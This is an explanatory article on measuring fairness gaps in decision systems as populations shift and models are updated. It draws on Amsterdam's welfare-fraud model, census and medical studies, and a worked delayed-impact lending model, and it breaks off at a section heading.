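# Fairness over time: how to assess decision systems as populations shift and systems are updated

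## What it means to assess fairness over time

Lenders, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use scoring systems to help decide whom to approve, treat, detain or investigate. A fairness assessment compares groups, such as women and men, on a stated measure, such as the share of applicants the system selects. The difference between two groups on that measure is the group gap. Assessors have usually measured gaps once, on one set of data. Assessing fairness over time means continuing to measure them after the system goes into use, as the people it scores, the software and the staff's habits change.

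Amsterdam's welfare office built a system called Smart Check, which gave each benefit application a risk score based on 15 items of data. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. The fullest account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that designed its own tests of the model.

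The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Western nationals. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants nearly disappeared. In mid-2023 it ran the corrected version on live applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

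Several things changed, or may have changed, between the two tests. The applicants were different people, applying more than a year later. The share of applications with problems may also have changed. The training data had never matched that share, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while the city's staff had flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The model was also a new version. Lighthouse Reports judged the threshold too low for the pilot, which would explain why the model flagged so many people but not why the bias changed direction. Staff practice mattered too. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third decided, and the city trained staff not to rely too heavily on the model. If those employees come to trust the score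 more or less, outcomes change even when the software stays the same.

Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause for the reversal. Its figures are also somewhat uncertain, because privacy law required the city to run the tests itself and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The register entry, last edited in September 2025, still includes the city's claim that the model treats groups more equally than the old procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics.

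Researchers call such systems sociotechnical. In the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, the word means that societal dynamics and human behaviour influence how AI systems work. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) list five errors that designers make when they leave the social setting out of a fairness analysis. One of them, the "ripple effect trap", is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the organisation that adopts it. An assessor's test result therefore applies only to the combination of people, model, threshold and staff that was tested, and is no longer valid once that combination changes.

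### Measuring a gap between two groups

The usual group measures all come from one table, which counts correct and wrong decisions separately for each group. The table below uses the rates that Lighthouse Reports published for Amsterdam's original model, converted into counts per 1,000 applicants.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, worth investigating | 354 | 209 |
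| Flagged, not worth investigating | 177 | 137 |
| Not flagged, worth investigating | 243 | 261 |
| Not flagged, not worth investigating | 226 | 393 |

The selection rate is the share of a whole group that the model flags. The model flags 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Demographic parity requires these rates to be equal.

The true-positive rate is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the model flags. Among applicants whose files deserved investigation, the model flagged 354 of 597 non-Dutch applicants (59%) and 44% of Dutch applicants. Equal opportunity requires this rate to be equal across groups. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, which was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

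A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs within each group. For example, about 70% of the people given a 70% risk should turn out to have the outcome. The table can't show whether this holds because it records only which side of the threshold each person fell on. It does show a related measure, the share of flags that were correct, which was 67% for non-Dutch applicants and 60% for Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants fared worse on this measure because flags against them were more often wrong.

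The city chose another measure, the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged (18% against 14%), to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice of measure depends on how a decision affects people. A high selection rate helps loan applicants but hurts welfare applicants, for whom selection means investigation.

Each criterion has known weaknesses. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model can satisfy demographic parity by selecting members of the disadvantaged group at random. Equal opportunity avoids this by counting only people with the outcome, but it assumes that the recorded outcomes are unbiased. In Amsterdam, caseworkers had supplied the outcome labels, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

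The criteria also conflict with one another whenever the outcome is more common in one group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the relation from the same kind of table. Write p for the base rate (the share of the group with the outcome), PPV for the share of flags that are correct, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Then, in each group:

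FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have equal PPV and TPR but different base rates p, their false-positive rates must differ. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, and the company behind it replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal PPV and TPR would make the false-positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

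Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores. A score can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, only when the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. These conditions can hold approximately only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. A more accurate model can shrink several gaps between groups at once, but it cannot close all of them while base rates differ unless it predicts perfectly. The theorems therefore do not establish the claim by Lighthouse Reports that reducing one gap always widens another.

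The formula matters for assessment over time because it includes the base rate, p. When a group's base rate changes, at least one of the other three quantities must also change, even if the model stays the same.

A change in base rates is one of several kinds of population shift, for which Barrainkua and colleagues give formal definitions:

- Covariate shift is a change in who is present, as measured by the model's input features, while people with the same features keep the same chance of the outcome. More welfare applicants with irregular incomes would be an example.
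- Base-rate shift (the survey's term is "label shift") is a change in how common the outcome is, while people with a given outcome keep the same mix of features.
- Concept shift is a change in how features relate to the outcome. A new benefit rule might turn an income pattern that used to be harmless into grounds for investigation.
- Demographic shift is a change in the relative size of the groups.

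Most real shifts combine several of these, and some are caused by the decision system itself. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor can cause concept shift, because people who act on its predictions change the outcomes it was built to predict.

### Static, longitudinal and dynamic assessment

A static assessment measures gaps between groups once, on one population and one version of the system. It can establish whether the system met a fairness criterion on those data. It requires a single set of cases that records each person's group, the decision and the eventual outcome. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe static assessment as the traditional way to study fairness and propose checking fairness while the system runs instead.

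A longitudinal assessment repeats the same measurement to find out whether and when the gap between groups has changed. It requires more data than a one-time assessment: dated decisions and outcomes for every period, group membership recorded in the same way throughout, and a log of system updates, including changes to the model, threshold, inputs and rules for use. Without the log, the assessor cannot tell whether an update or a shift in the population changed the gap. Outcome data is often the scarcest. Loan repayment, for example, takes years to observe, and a lender observes it only for the people it approved, a problem known as selective labels.

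A single measurement can miss changes in fairness, as property assessment in Cook County, Illinois, shows. The county assigns each home a value that determines its property tax, and it had long valued cheap homes too high relative to their sale prices. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) tracked this with a slope instead of a gap between two groups. A slope of zero means that cheap and expensive homes have the same ratio of assessed value to price, and a negative slope means that cheap homes have the higher ratio. In the southern suburbs, the slope went from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 while the 2017 values were still in force. Prices had risen faster in cheap neighbourhoods, so the frozen assessments there became less excessive.

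The county then introduced a machine-learning model area by area. In Chicago in 2021, the model removed about half of the disparity. In the northern and southern suburbs over the next two years, the slope did not measurably improve. An evaluator who saw only one of these deployments could have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changing house prices. Liu uses Davis and colleagues' (2025) term "fairness drift" to mean a change in the gaps between groups after deployment, whatever the cause.

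A dynamic assessment models how decisions and people affect each other, to judge where group outcomes are heading. It therefore requires an account of how people respond to decisions, which records of past decisions don't supply by themselves. For instance, a lender's refusals may lower the later credit scores of the people refused, the kind of effect Lydia Liu and colleagues modelled in 2018. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates many possible histories for each configuration of a system, then tests which design choices and outside conditions most affect long-term fairness. The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the assumed responses. A sensitivity analysis identifies the assumptions that matter most, but assessors still have to check those against real behaviour.

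*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) contrasts analysis of "a snapshot of reality" with analysis in dynamic settings. But much of the literature uses "long-term", "dynamic", "temporal" and "sequential" fairness interchangeably, as Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) complain in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*. Their survey uses "long-term fairness" as the umbrella term and divides the field into four problem settings. Dynamic modelling, the largest, covers repeated decisions in a changing environment. Distribution shift covers differences between the training data and the population the system meets in use. Delayed impact covers effects on people that appear only after a lag, and performative prediction covers predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to forecast. The survey also sorts the work by modelling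 method, from simple urn models to reinforcement learning, and by fairness criterion. Gohar, Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from distribution shift, the four settings overlap too much to separate cleanly.

### Equal every year, unequal over two years

Two groups can have unequal outcomes over several years even if a static assessment finds a gap of zero in every year. Suppose a lender approves 80% of qualified applicants from both groups in year one and 50% from both in year two, so equal opportunity holds in each year. But group A has 100 qualified applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100.

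| Qualified applicants approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Year two | 150 of 300 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Both years together | 230 of 400 (57.5%) | 290 of 400 (72.5%) |

The pooled gap is 15 percentage points because most of group A applied in the strict year. Averaging the yearly rates instead gives 65% for both groups.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, give a starker case. A bank rejects everyone in the first round, when 1 blue and 100 red applicants apply, and approves everyone in the second, when 100 blue and 1 red apply. The two groups have equal approval rates in each round, yet over both rounds the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones. Xu and colleagues argue for adding up each group's approvals and applicants across rounds before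 dividing, because a gap computed round by round weights people differently according to when they applied. Each of the 100 red applicants rejected in the first round counts for a hundredth as much as the one red applicant approved in the second. One of several proposed criteria for long-term fairness is based on this argument.

An assessor cannot judge fairness from the pooled figure alone. If the lender became stricter because its funding ran short, it treated every applicant like the others who applied that year, and the pooled gap reflects timing. If it became stricter because more people from group A had started to apply, an assessor who looked only at the yearly figures would miss this. Pooling can also conceal unfairness. If the lender approved 80% of A and 50% of B in one year and the reverse in the next, with equal numbers of applicants throughout, the pooled rates would be identical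 even though it treated the groups unequally in both years. An assessor therefore needs the yearly rates, the pooled rates and the number of qualified applicants behind each.

The invented lender also got worse for everybody, and a report of only its yearly gaps, both zero, would leave that out. A gap can close because the worse-off group gains or because the better-off group loses. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second route "levelling down" and find it common among methods that enforce equality between groups. In cancer screening, it would mean missing more tumours in the better-served group without finding any more in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum acceptable rates for every group as an alternative to equality alone. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare updated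 models with a frozen model (the original left unchanged). They likewise hold that anyone who claims an update reduced disparity must report performance for each group separately.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona Activa, the hiring service of Barcelona's city council. The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to about 9%, with declines for both sexes. If each group's rate had halved, the gap would have shrunk to about 3.3 points with no change in women's chances relative to men's, so the general decline could account for more than half of the narrowing. Galdón-Clavell suggests that more people were competing for each vacancy and concludes that the aggregated data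 cannot show whether the service had become fairer to women.

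## Population change under an unchanged model

A gap between groups can widen while the model stays the same, because the people it scores have changed. Suppose a lender's model approves 90% of qualified applicants with full credit records and 60% of those with thin ones, regardless of group. At first, 20% of qualified applicants in group A and 10% in group B have thin records. Some years later, group A's applicants are younger and half of the qualified ones have thin records, while group B has not changed.

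| Qualified applicants | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% |
| Group B approved | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% | 87% |
| Gap | 3 points | 12 points |
| Everyone approved, if A is a tenth of the total | 86.7% | 85.8% |

The gap has quadrupled, but the overall rate has fallen by less than a percentage point, because nine in ten qualified applicants belong to group B. A lender that tracked only the overall rate would probably miss the wider gap.

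The model still scores thin records from A and B the same way. It recognises qualified people less often when their records are thin, and A now has more of these people. The gap always equals 0.3 times the difference between the two groups' shares of thin records.

### Four ways a gap can move

The lender's case is a covariate shift, provided that people with a given record are as likely to be qualified as before. A covariate shift can change selection rates, true-positive rates, false-positive rates and the share of flags that are correct, since all of these are averages over the people in the population. However, a score that was calibrated for every combination of features stays calibrated when some combinations become more common, while one that was calibrated only on average within a group may not.

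A hospital can cause a shift of this kind by using a model on more people. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In the model's first year, about 19 flagged patients had to be screened to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began to score a much broader population, and the number rose to 136. Among the kind of patients originally scored, it was only 22. Davis and colleagues did not split these figures by demographic group, but a group that made up more of the newly scored patients would have received more of the false alarms.

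A base-rate shift works differently. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove that true-positive and false-positive rates stay put, because people with a given outcome keep the same mix of features. The selection rate is a weighted average of those two rates, and the weights change with the base rate p:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

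Suppose a model selects 80% of people with the outcome and 20% of people without it, in both groups, and half of each group has the outcome. Both selection rates are 50%. If the base rate in group A then falls to 30%, equal opportunity still holds, because the model still selects 80% of people with the outcome in each group. But A's selection rate falls to 38%, which opens a 12-point gap in demographic parity, and the share of correct selections in A drops from 80% to 63%. Calibration also fails, because people in A with a score of 70% now have only a 50% chance of the outcome.

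Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a model with any predictive power can satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of base rates only if the changes in the two groups offset each other exactly. In this example, both base rates would have to move by the same number of percentage points. Equal opportunity therefore seems safer where base rates are likely to change, but only if people with the outcome have the same mix of characteristics as before. A recession that doubles loan defaults, for example, also changes who defaults, so the true-positive rates change too.

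Concept shift doesn't change an unchanged model's selection rates, but it can widen the gap between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants approved. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a steady job and refuses every freelancer. Half of group A and a tenth of group B are freelancers. In both groups, 90% of people with steady jobs and 30% of freelancers would repay a loan. Then freelance work becomes more secure, and 60% of freelancers would repay. The lender approves the same people as before, so the selection rates stay at 50% for A and 90% for B. But the share of creditworthy applicants it approves falls from 75% to 60% in A and from 96% to 93% in B, widening the gap from 21 points to 33. Because of selective labels, the lender could not see this change in its own data, where 90% of approved applicants still repay.

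Changes in data recording are a fourth cause. Thin records might have become more common in Group A because a company that reports rent payments stopped sending its data, even though the same people were applying. The gap would still grow from 3 points to 12, but the remedy would be to restore the data. Davis and colleagues list changes in information systems, such as revised data standards, among the causes of deteriorating clinical models, and note that correcting a technical error is sometimes enough. If staff change how they record outcomes, true-positive rates and calibration change even though the decisions are the same. Changing how they record group membership moves people from one group's figures to the other's.

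| What changes | Selection rates | True- and false-positive rates | Share of flags that are correct | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of features (covariate shift) | Can move | Can move | Can move | Holds if the score was right for every combination of features |
| Base rate | Move | Stay | Move | Fails |
| Link between features and outcome (concept shift) | Stay | Can move | Can move | Can fail |
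| Recording of features | Can move | Can move | Can move | Can fail |
| Relative size of the groups only | Stay | Stay | Stay | Holds |

### Census predictions across years and states

The best-known measurements of fairness over time use US census surveys. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a model on national data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested it unchanged on data from each year to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant. The same was true of versions they had corrected using the 2014 data and three different methods. The effects of moving a model between states were far less predictable. Accuracy and the gap could each go up or down, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in one state could violate it in another.

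Concept shift would explain falling accuracy with a steady gap. As wages rose, more people with the same job and education crossed the fixed $50,000 line, but the model kept selecting the same kinds of people. However, Ding and colleagues report similar results for other fairness criteria, which concept shift could have disturbed. Perhaps the population changed little in four years. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) supports this explanation. It took a model trained on California's 2014 data and measured how far each state's 2018 data had moved from what the model had learned. For predicting employment, California's data had moved the least, so four years made less difference than being in another state.

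National figures can also hide local changes. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey but trained models on individual states' 2014 data. By 2018, such a model could have both lower accuracy and a larger demographic parity gap. None of these results covers a recession or a pandemic, so they are weak evidence that a gap will generally stay constant.

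### Medical models in new settings

The changes were larger in medicine. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to identify skin conditions from photographs and patient information, using 12,024 cases from a remote dermatology service in two US states. A prediction counted as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

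The researchers then tested which parts of the data had changed. For each variable, they reweighted the two datasets to match on its presumed causes and checked whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older (a median age of 44 against 40), some conditions were more or less common among patients of the same age and sex, and the images themselves differed. Sex was also recorded differently, mostly by clinicians in the US data and by patients themselves in the Colombian data. Because these changes occurred together, none of the conditions that would preserve a fairness measure held.

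In a second case, within one Boston hospital, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care to predict stays longer than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from being among the groups with lower accuracy in general care to being among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7.

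Schrouff and colleagues also tried correcting the model beforehand, adjusting its predictions so that true-positive and false-positive rates were equal across age groups in general intensive care. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8 but raised it to 11.4 in the cardiac units. A correction fits the population it was tuned on, as Amsterdam also found when its reweighted welfare model went live.

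Both medical tests compare places or wards, so they give little information about how fast a gap changes within a single place or ward. They do show that a small gap among the original patients is poor evidence of a small gap among different patients.

### Does a larger shift mean a larger gap?

An assessor cannot infer how unfair a model has become from how far the data has moved. In the lender's example, if the share of thin records rises by 30 percentage points in both groups, to 50% in A and 40% in B, the gap stays at 3 points, even though the overall approval rate for qualified applicants drops from 86.7% to 77.7%. If the share rises by 10 points in B and stays the same in A, the gap disappears. A shift in a feature that the model ignores, however large, does not change its decisions.

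In *Is it Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on five datasets: student records from two Australian university courses, bank fraud, income and criminal reoffending. They compared four ordinary kinds of model with seven fairness algorithms, using ten fairness measures. For each group, they calculated how much the six most important features had changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and took the difference between the groups.

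In one university course, that difference rose from 0.15 just before the Covid-19 pandemic to 0.20 during it, but the gap in true- and false-positive rates shrank from 0.07 to 0.05. The disadvantaged group's data had shifted more in both periods, yet the difference in error rates was unfavourable to that group before the pandemic and favourable to it during the pandemic. Deho and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of a shift do not correlate with the size and direction of unfairness.

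That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Each dataset supplied only two later periods, and the course in the example had 1,427 students over six years, so a change from 0.07 to 0.05 could be due to chance. The researchers created the shifts in the income and reoffending data themselves. They also assumed that the link between features and outcomes had stayed the same, which is doubtful for courses that moved online in 2020. And they report an important exception. Gaps tended to be large where the most influential features had changed a lot, and by different amounts in the two groups. In the university data, the gap reached 0.28 on one measure. Gaps were small in the fraud data, where those features had barely changed.

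The size of a shift is thus a rough warning at best. A better predictor is how many more people in each group now belong to the kinds of cases the model handles badly, such as applicants with little information on file. *DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide when to retrain a model. It searches for regions of the data that involve a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and where the model is often wrong. It treats a shift as harmful, and retrains the model, only if those regions make up a larger share of the new cases or a fairness measure gets worse.

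The tests of the method are much less persuasive than the idea. Hulcelle and colleagues trained models on Californian census data to predict who owned a home, then applied them to other states. After retraining, the equal opportunity score (higher is better) rose from 0.989 to 0.990, while on the reoffending data it fell from 0.76 to 0.75. In the comparison with Florida, the supposedly harmful region contained three people. With so little unfairness to repair, the experiments could hardly show whether the method separates harmful shifts from harmless ones.

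### What theory can guarantee

If an assessor can limit how far each group will shift, mathematics can limit how far the gap will grow. Chen and colleagues prove a general bound, which for two groups comes to:

new gap ≤ old gap + L_A × B_A + L_B × B_B

Here B_A is the largest shift the assessor expects in group A, and L_A is the most the gap can grow for each unit of that shift. B_B and L_B are the same quantities for group B. In the lender's case, L_A and L_B are both 0.3. If the share of thin records could move by up to 30 points in A and 10 in B, the gap could not exceed 3 + 9 + 3 = 15 points. It would reach 15 if thin records rose to half of A and fell to zero in B.

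The bound assumes the worst population within set limits, so it doesn't require an explanation of why people change, but someone has to choose the limits. The invented lender's model has one relevant feature and a known weakness, whereas a real model may have hundreds of features, and nobody knows in advance how far next year's applicants will differ from this year's. Cautious limits may make the bound too high to be useful, and optimistic ones may turn out to be wrong. Chen and colleagues calculated usable bounds on the census data even where their simplifying assumptions held only approximately, but they did so for a shift that had already happened.

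Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, instead calculate the largest gap across all populations within a chosen distance of the test data. The distance measures how much people's features would have to change to turn one population into the other. Their method assigns infinite distance to any change in a person's group or outcome, so every population it considers has the same base rates and group sizes as the test data. Base-rate shifts are known to upset demographic parity, but a model could pass this test for demographic parity and still fail after such a shift.

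Ehyaei and colleagues also show that measured gaps can vary widely when nothing has shifted. They repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 people from the same dataset and applied the same model to each. The lender would have this problem too. If it tested 1,000 qualified applicants before the change and another 1,000 after, with 100 from group A each time, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 11.5 points, so the lender could not distinguish the real increase of 9 points from chance.

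Other researchers try to train models that stay fair after a shift. One approach uses only features whose relationship to groups and outcomes doesn't change with the shift. Schrouff and colleagues found that this could leave no usable features in the intensive-care case. Another approach removes information about group membership from the model's internal representation of each person. When the outcome is more common in one group, anything that predicts the outcome also reveals something about the group, so removing group information also removes information that helps predict the outcome. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested such methods under several base rates and found that removing group information can create new bias.

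*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) addresses changes in the relative size of groups. If a model selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%. The slope of that decline is the demographic parity gap. The paper's method trains 30 models on data reweighted to different group mixes, then combines them so that the overall selection rate stays close to a target for any mix within a set range.

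The guarantee assumes that the people within each group stay the same. Under that assumption, the gap between the groups would stay the same even without the method, as the last row of the table of shifts shows, so the method's contribution is control over the overall rate. Taturyan and colleagues trained it on California's census data and tested it on 11 other states with different racial compositions. It stayed closer to the target than the alternatives, but its selection rate still varied from state to state because the people within each group differed too. On an older census dataset, it lost more accuracy than the alternatives at low demographic parity gaps.

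A lender or hospital can also leave the scoring model alone and move its thresholds. Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating each group's new base rate from recent cases whose outcomes are still unknown, correcting the scores, and choosing a separate threshold for each group. This method requires knowing everyone's group at the time of the decision, and it assumes that only base rates have changed. They tested it on 1994 census records, resampled so that this assumption held. The demographic parity gap fell from 0.189 to 0.013, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the thresholds. On simulated data, the full method reduced the gap from 0.106 to 0.020, while changing only the thresholds reduced it to 0.023. Equalising selection rates in the simulation also raised the gap in true- and false-positive rates from 0.029 to about 0.15, although the base-rate shift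 alone would have left that gap unchanged.

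## How one round of decisions changes the groups judged

A lender's decisions change the credit records of the people it lends to. Borrowers who repay improve their records, and those who default damage them. If a fairness rule leads the lender to lend more to a disadvantaged group, and many of the additional borrowers default, the group's average credit score can fall. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) works out when this happens.

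### A model of one round of lending

The model starts from each group's distribution of credit scores. Write π(x) for the share of the group with score x, and ρ(x) for the chance that a person with that score would repay a loan. The bank chooses a selection policy, τ(x), which is the share of people with score x who get a loan. On each loan it earns u(x) on average, combining the profit from repayment with the loss from default. The borrower's score changes by Δ(x) on average, since repayment raises it and default lowers it. The group's mean score then changes by

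Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores. Refused applicants keep their scores, so they add nothing to the sum. The bank's total profit is the same sum with u(x) in place of Δ(x), calculated for each group and weighted by the group's share of the population.

Liu and colleagues compare three banks that all maximise profit. The first has no fairness constraint, the second must lend to each group at the same rate (demographic parity), and the third must lend at the same rate to the people in each group who would repay (equal opportunity). Each bank lends to the highest-scoring applicants first, but the two constrained banks may set a different cutoff for each group, which could be open to legal challenge.

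Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150, while the bank gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. On average, a loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying then raises that person's score by 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points and earns the bank 0.5 units. A loan to someone with a 50% chance lowers the score by an average of 37.5 points and loses the bank an average of 1.5 units. Group A makes up 22% of applicants, and 40% of its members have a 90% chance of repaying, while the other 60% have a 50% chance. Everyone in group B has a 90% chance.

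| Policy | Share of A who get loans | Share of B who get loans | Change in A's mean score | Change in B's mean score | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 40% | 100% | +21 | +52.5 | 43.4 |
| Demographic parity | 100% | 100% | −1.5 | +52.5 | 23.6 |
| Equal opportunity | 40% | 55% | +21 | +28.6 | 25.7 |

The profit-maximising bank lends only to people with the 90% chance, which raises A's mean by 0.4 × 52.5 = 21 points. Under demographic parity, the bank must either lend to the riskier 60% of A or refuse 60% of B. Per 100 applicants, the extra loans in A would cost the bank 19.8 units and the refusals in B would cost 23.4, so the bank lends to everyone. The riskier borrowers' losses then outweigh the safer borrowers' gains, and A's mean falls by 1.5 points.

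Under equal opportunity, the bank keeps its original policy in A. Of every 100 people in A, 66 would repay, and the bank lends to 36 of those 66, or 55%. It matches that rate in B by lending to 55% of the group, chosen by lottery because everyone in B has the same score. Nobody in A gains, so the bank meets the criterion purely by levelling down. The gap between the groups' mean scores widens by 7.6 points, less than the 31.5 under maximum profit and the 54 under demographic parity.

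These results depend on the size of group A. If A made up more than 25% of applicants, a bank under demographic parity would save money by refusing 60% of group B instead, and A's mean would rise by 21 points. If A made up less than about 20%, a bank under equal opportunity would also lend to everyone, and A's mean would fall by 1.5 points.

### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues' "outcome curve" plots the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets loans. For group A, the curve rises from zero to +21 when the bank lends to 40% of the group, then falls, crossing zero at 96% and reaching −1.5 at 100%. The curve can have only one peak or plateau, because each additional borrower has a lower score than the last and so benefits less on average.

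A policy causes active harm if it lowers the group's mean score, and relative harm if it leaves that mean lower than a profit-maximising bank would. Lending to 70% of A, for example, would raise the mean by 9.75 points, but this is a relative harm because a profit-maximising bank would raise it by 21.

In this example no fairness criterion could help A, because the profit-maximising bank already lends at the peak of the curve. A bank will often stop short of the peak. With these numbers, the bank profits on average only from borrowers with more than an 80% chance of repaying, but a borrower's score rises on average if that chance is above about 67%. Loans to people between those two points would raise their scores on average but lose the bank money. If the riskier 60% of A had a 75% chance of repaying, each would gain 18.75 points on average from a loan. Either criterion would then lead the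 bank to lend to everyone, and A's mean would rise by 32.25 points instead of 21. A fairness criterion helps a group when the additional loans go mostly to people in this middle range, and it can do harm when lending extends below it.

Liu and colleagues assume that any loan profitable for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. This is usually plausible, since a bank loses the whole sum on a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan. Under this assumption, they prove that profit maximisation never causes active harm, while demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, no change or decline, depending on the score distributions and group sizes. A small disadvantaged group is at particular risk of too much lending, because bad loans to a few people cost the bank less than refusing good customers in the larger group.

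Equal opportunity tends to be the more cautious criterion. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's scores are lower, and some further conditions hold, then for some group sizes demographic parity causes active harm while equal opportunity brings improvement. The opposite can happen with other distributions, so neither criterion is always safer.

Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30% of A would certainly repay and the rest never would. A profit-maximising bank lends to exactly those 30%, so it reaches everyone in A who would repay. In B, 60% have a 90% chance of repaying and 40% have a 70% chance. The bank lends only to the 60%, so it reaches only 66% of the people in B who would repay. With the group sizes and profits used above, the most profitable way to equalise these shares is to refuse a third of the good borrowers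 in A. The lending rate in A falls from 30% to 20%, although it was already half the rate in B. Demographic parity cannot have this effect, because it never reduces lending to the group with the lower lending rate.

### Tests on credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They compared Black and white borrowers, setting their shares of the population at 18% and 82%. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months. As in the example above, repayment raised a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowered it by 150.

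When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximisation did, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank was more cautious overall, and none of the three policies lowered the mean score. Whether a fairness rule helps or hurts borrowers can therefore depend on the lender's profit margin.

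The experiment is a simulation based on real scores and repayment rates. No bank adopted these policies, and the researchers chose the profits and score changes. The data also conflicted with the theory's simplifying assumption that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The researchers therefore used separate repayment rates for Black and white borrowers, and noted that the scores might be less accurate for one group.

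Inaccurate scores can strengthen the case for a fairness criterion. If a bank's scores systematically understate how likely people in A are to repay, a profit-maximising bank lends to too few of them, and lending to more of them is more likely to help. Suppose the riskier 60% of A in the example had a 75% chance of repaying, but the bank believed it was 50%. Demographic parity would still lead the bank to lend to everyone, and A's mean would rise by 32.25 points instead of falling by 1.5. Assessors therefore need to check whether a group's scores are accurate before judging whether parity will hurt that group.

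### How much depends on the assumptions

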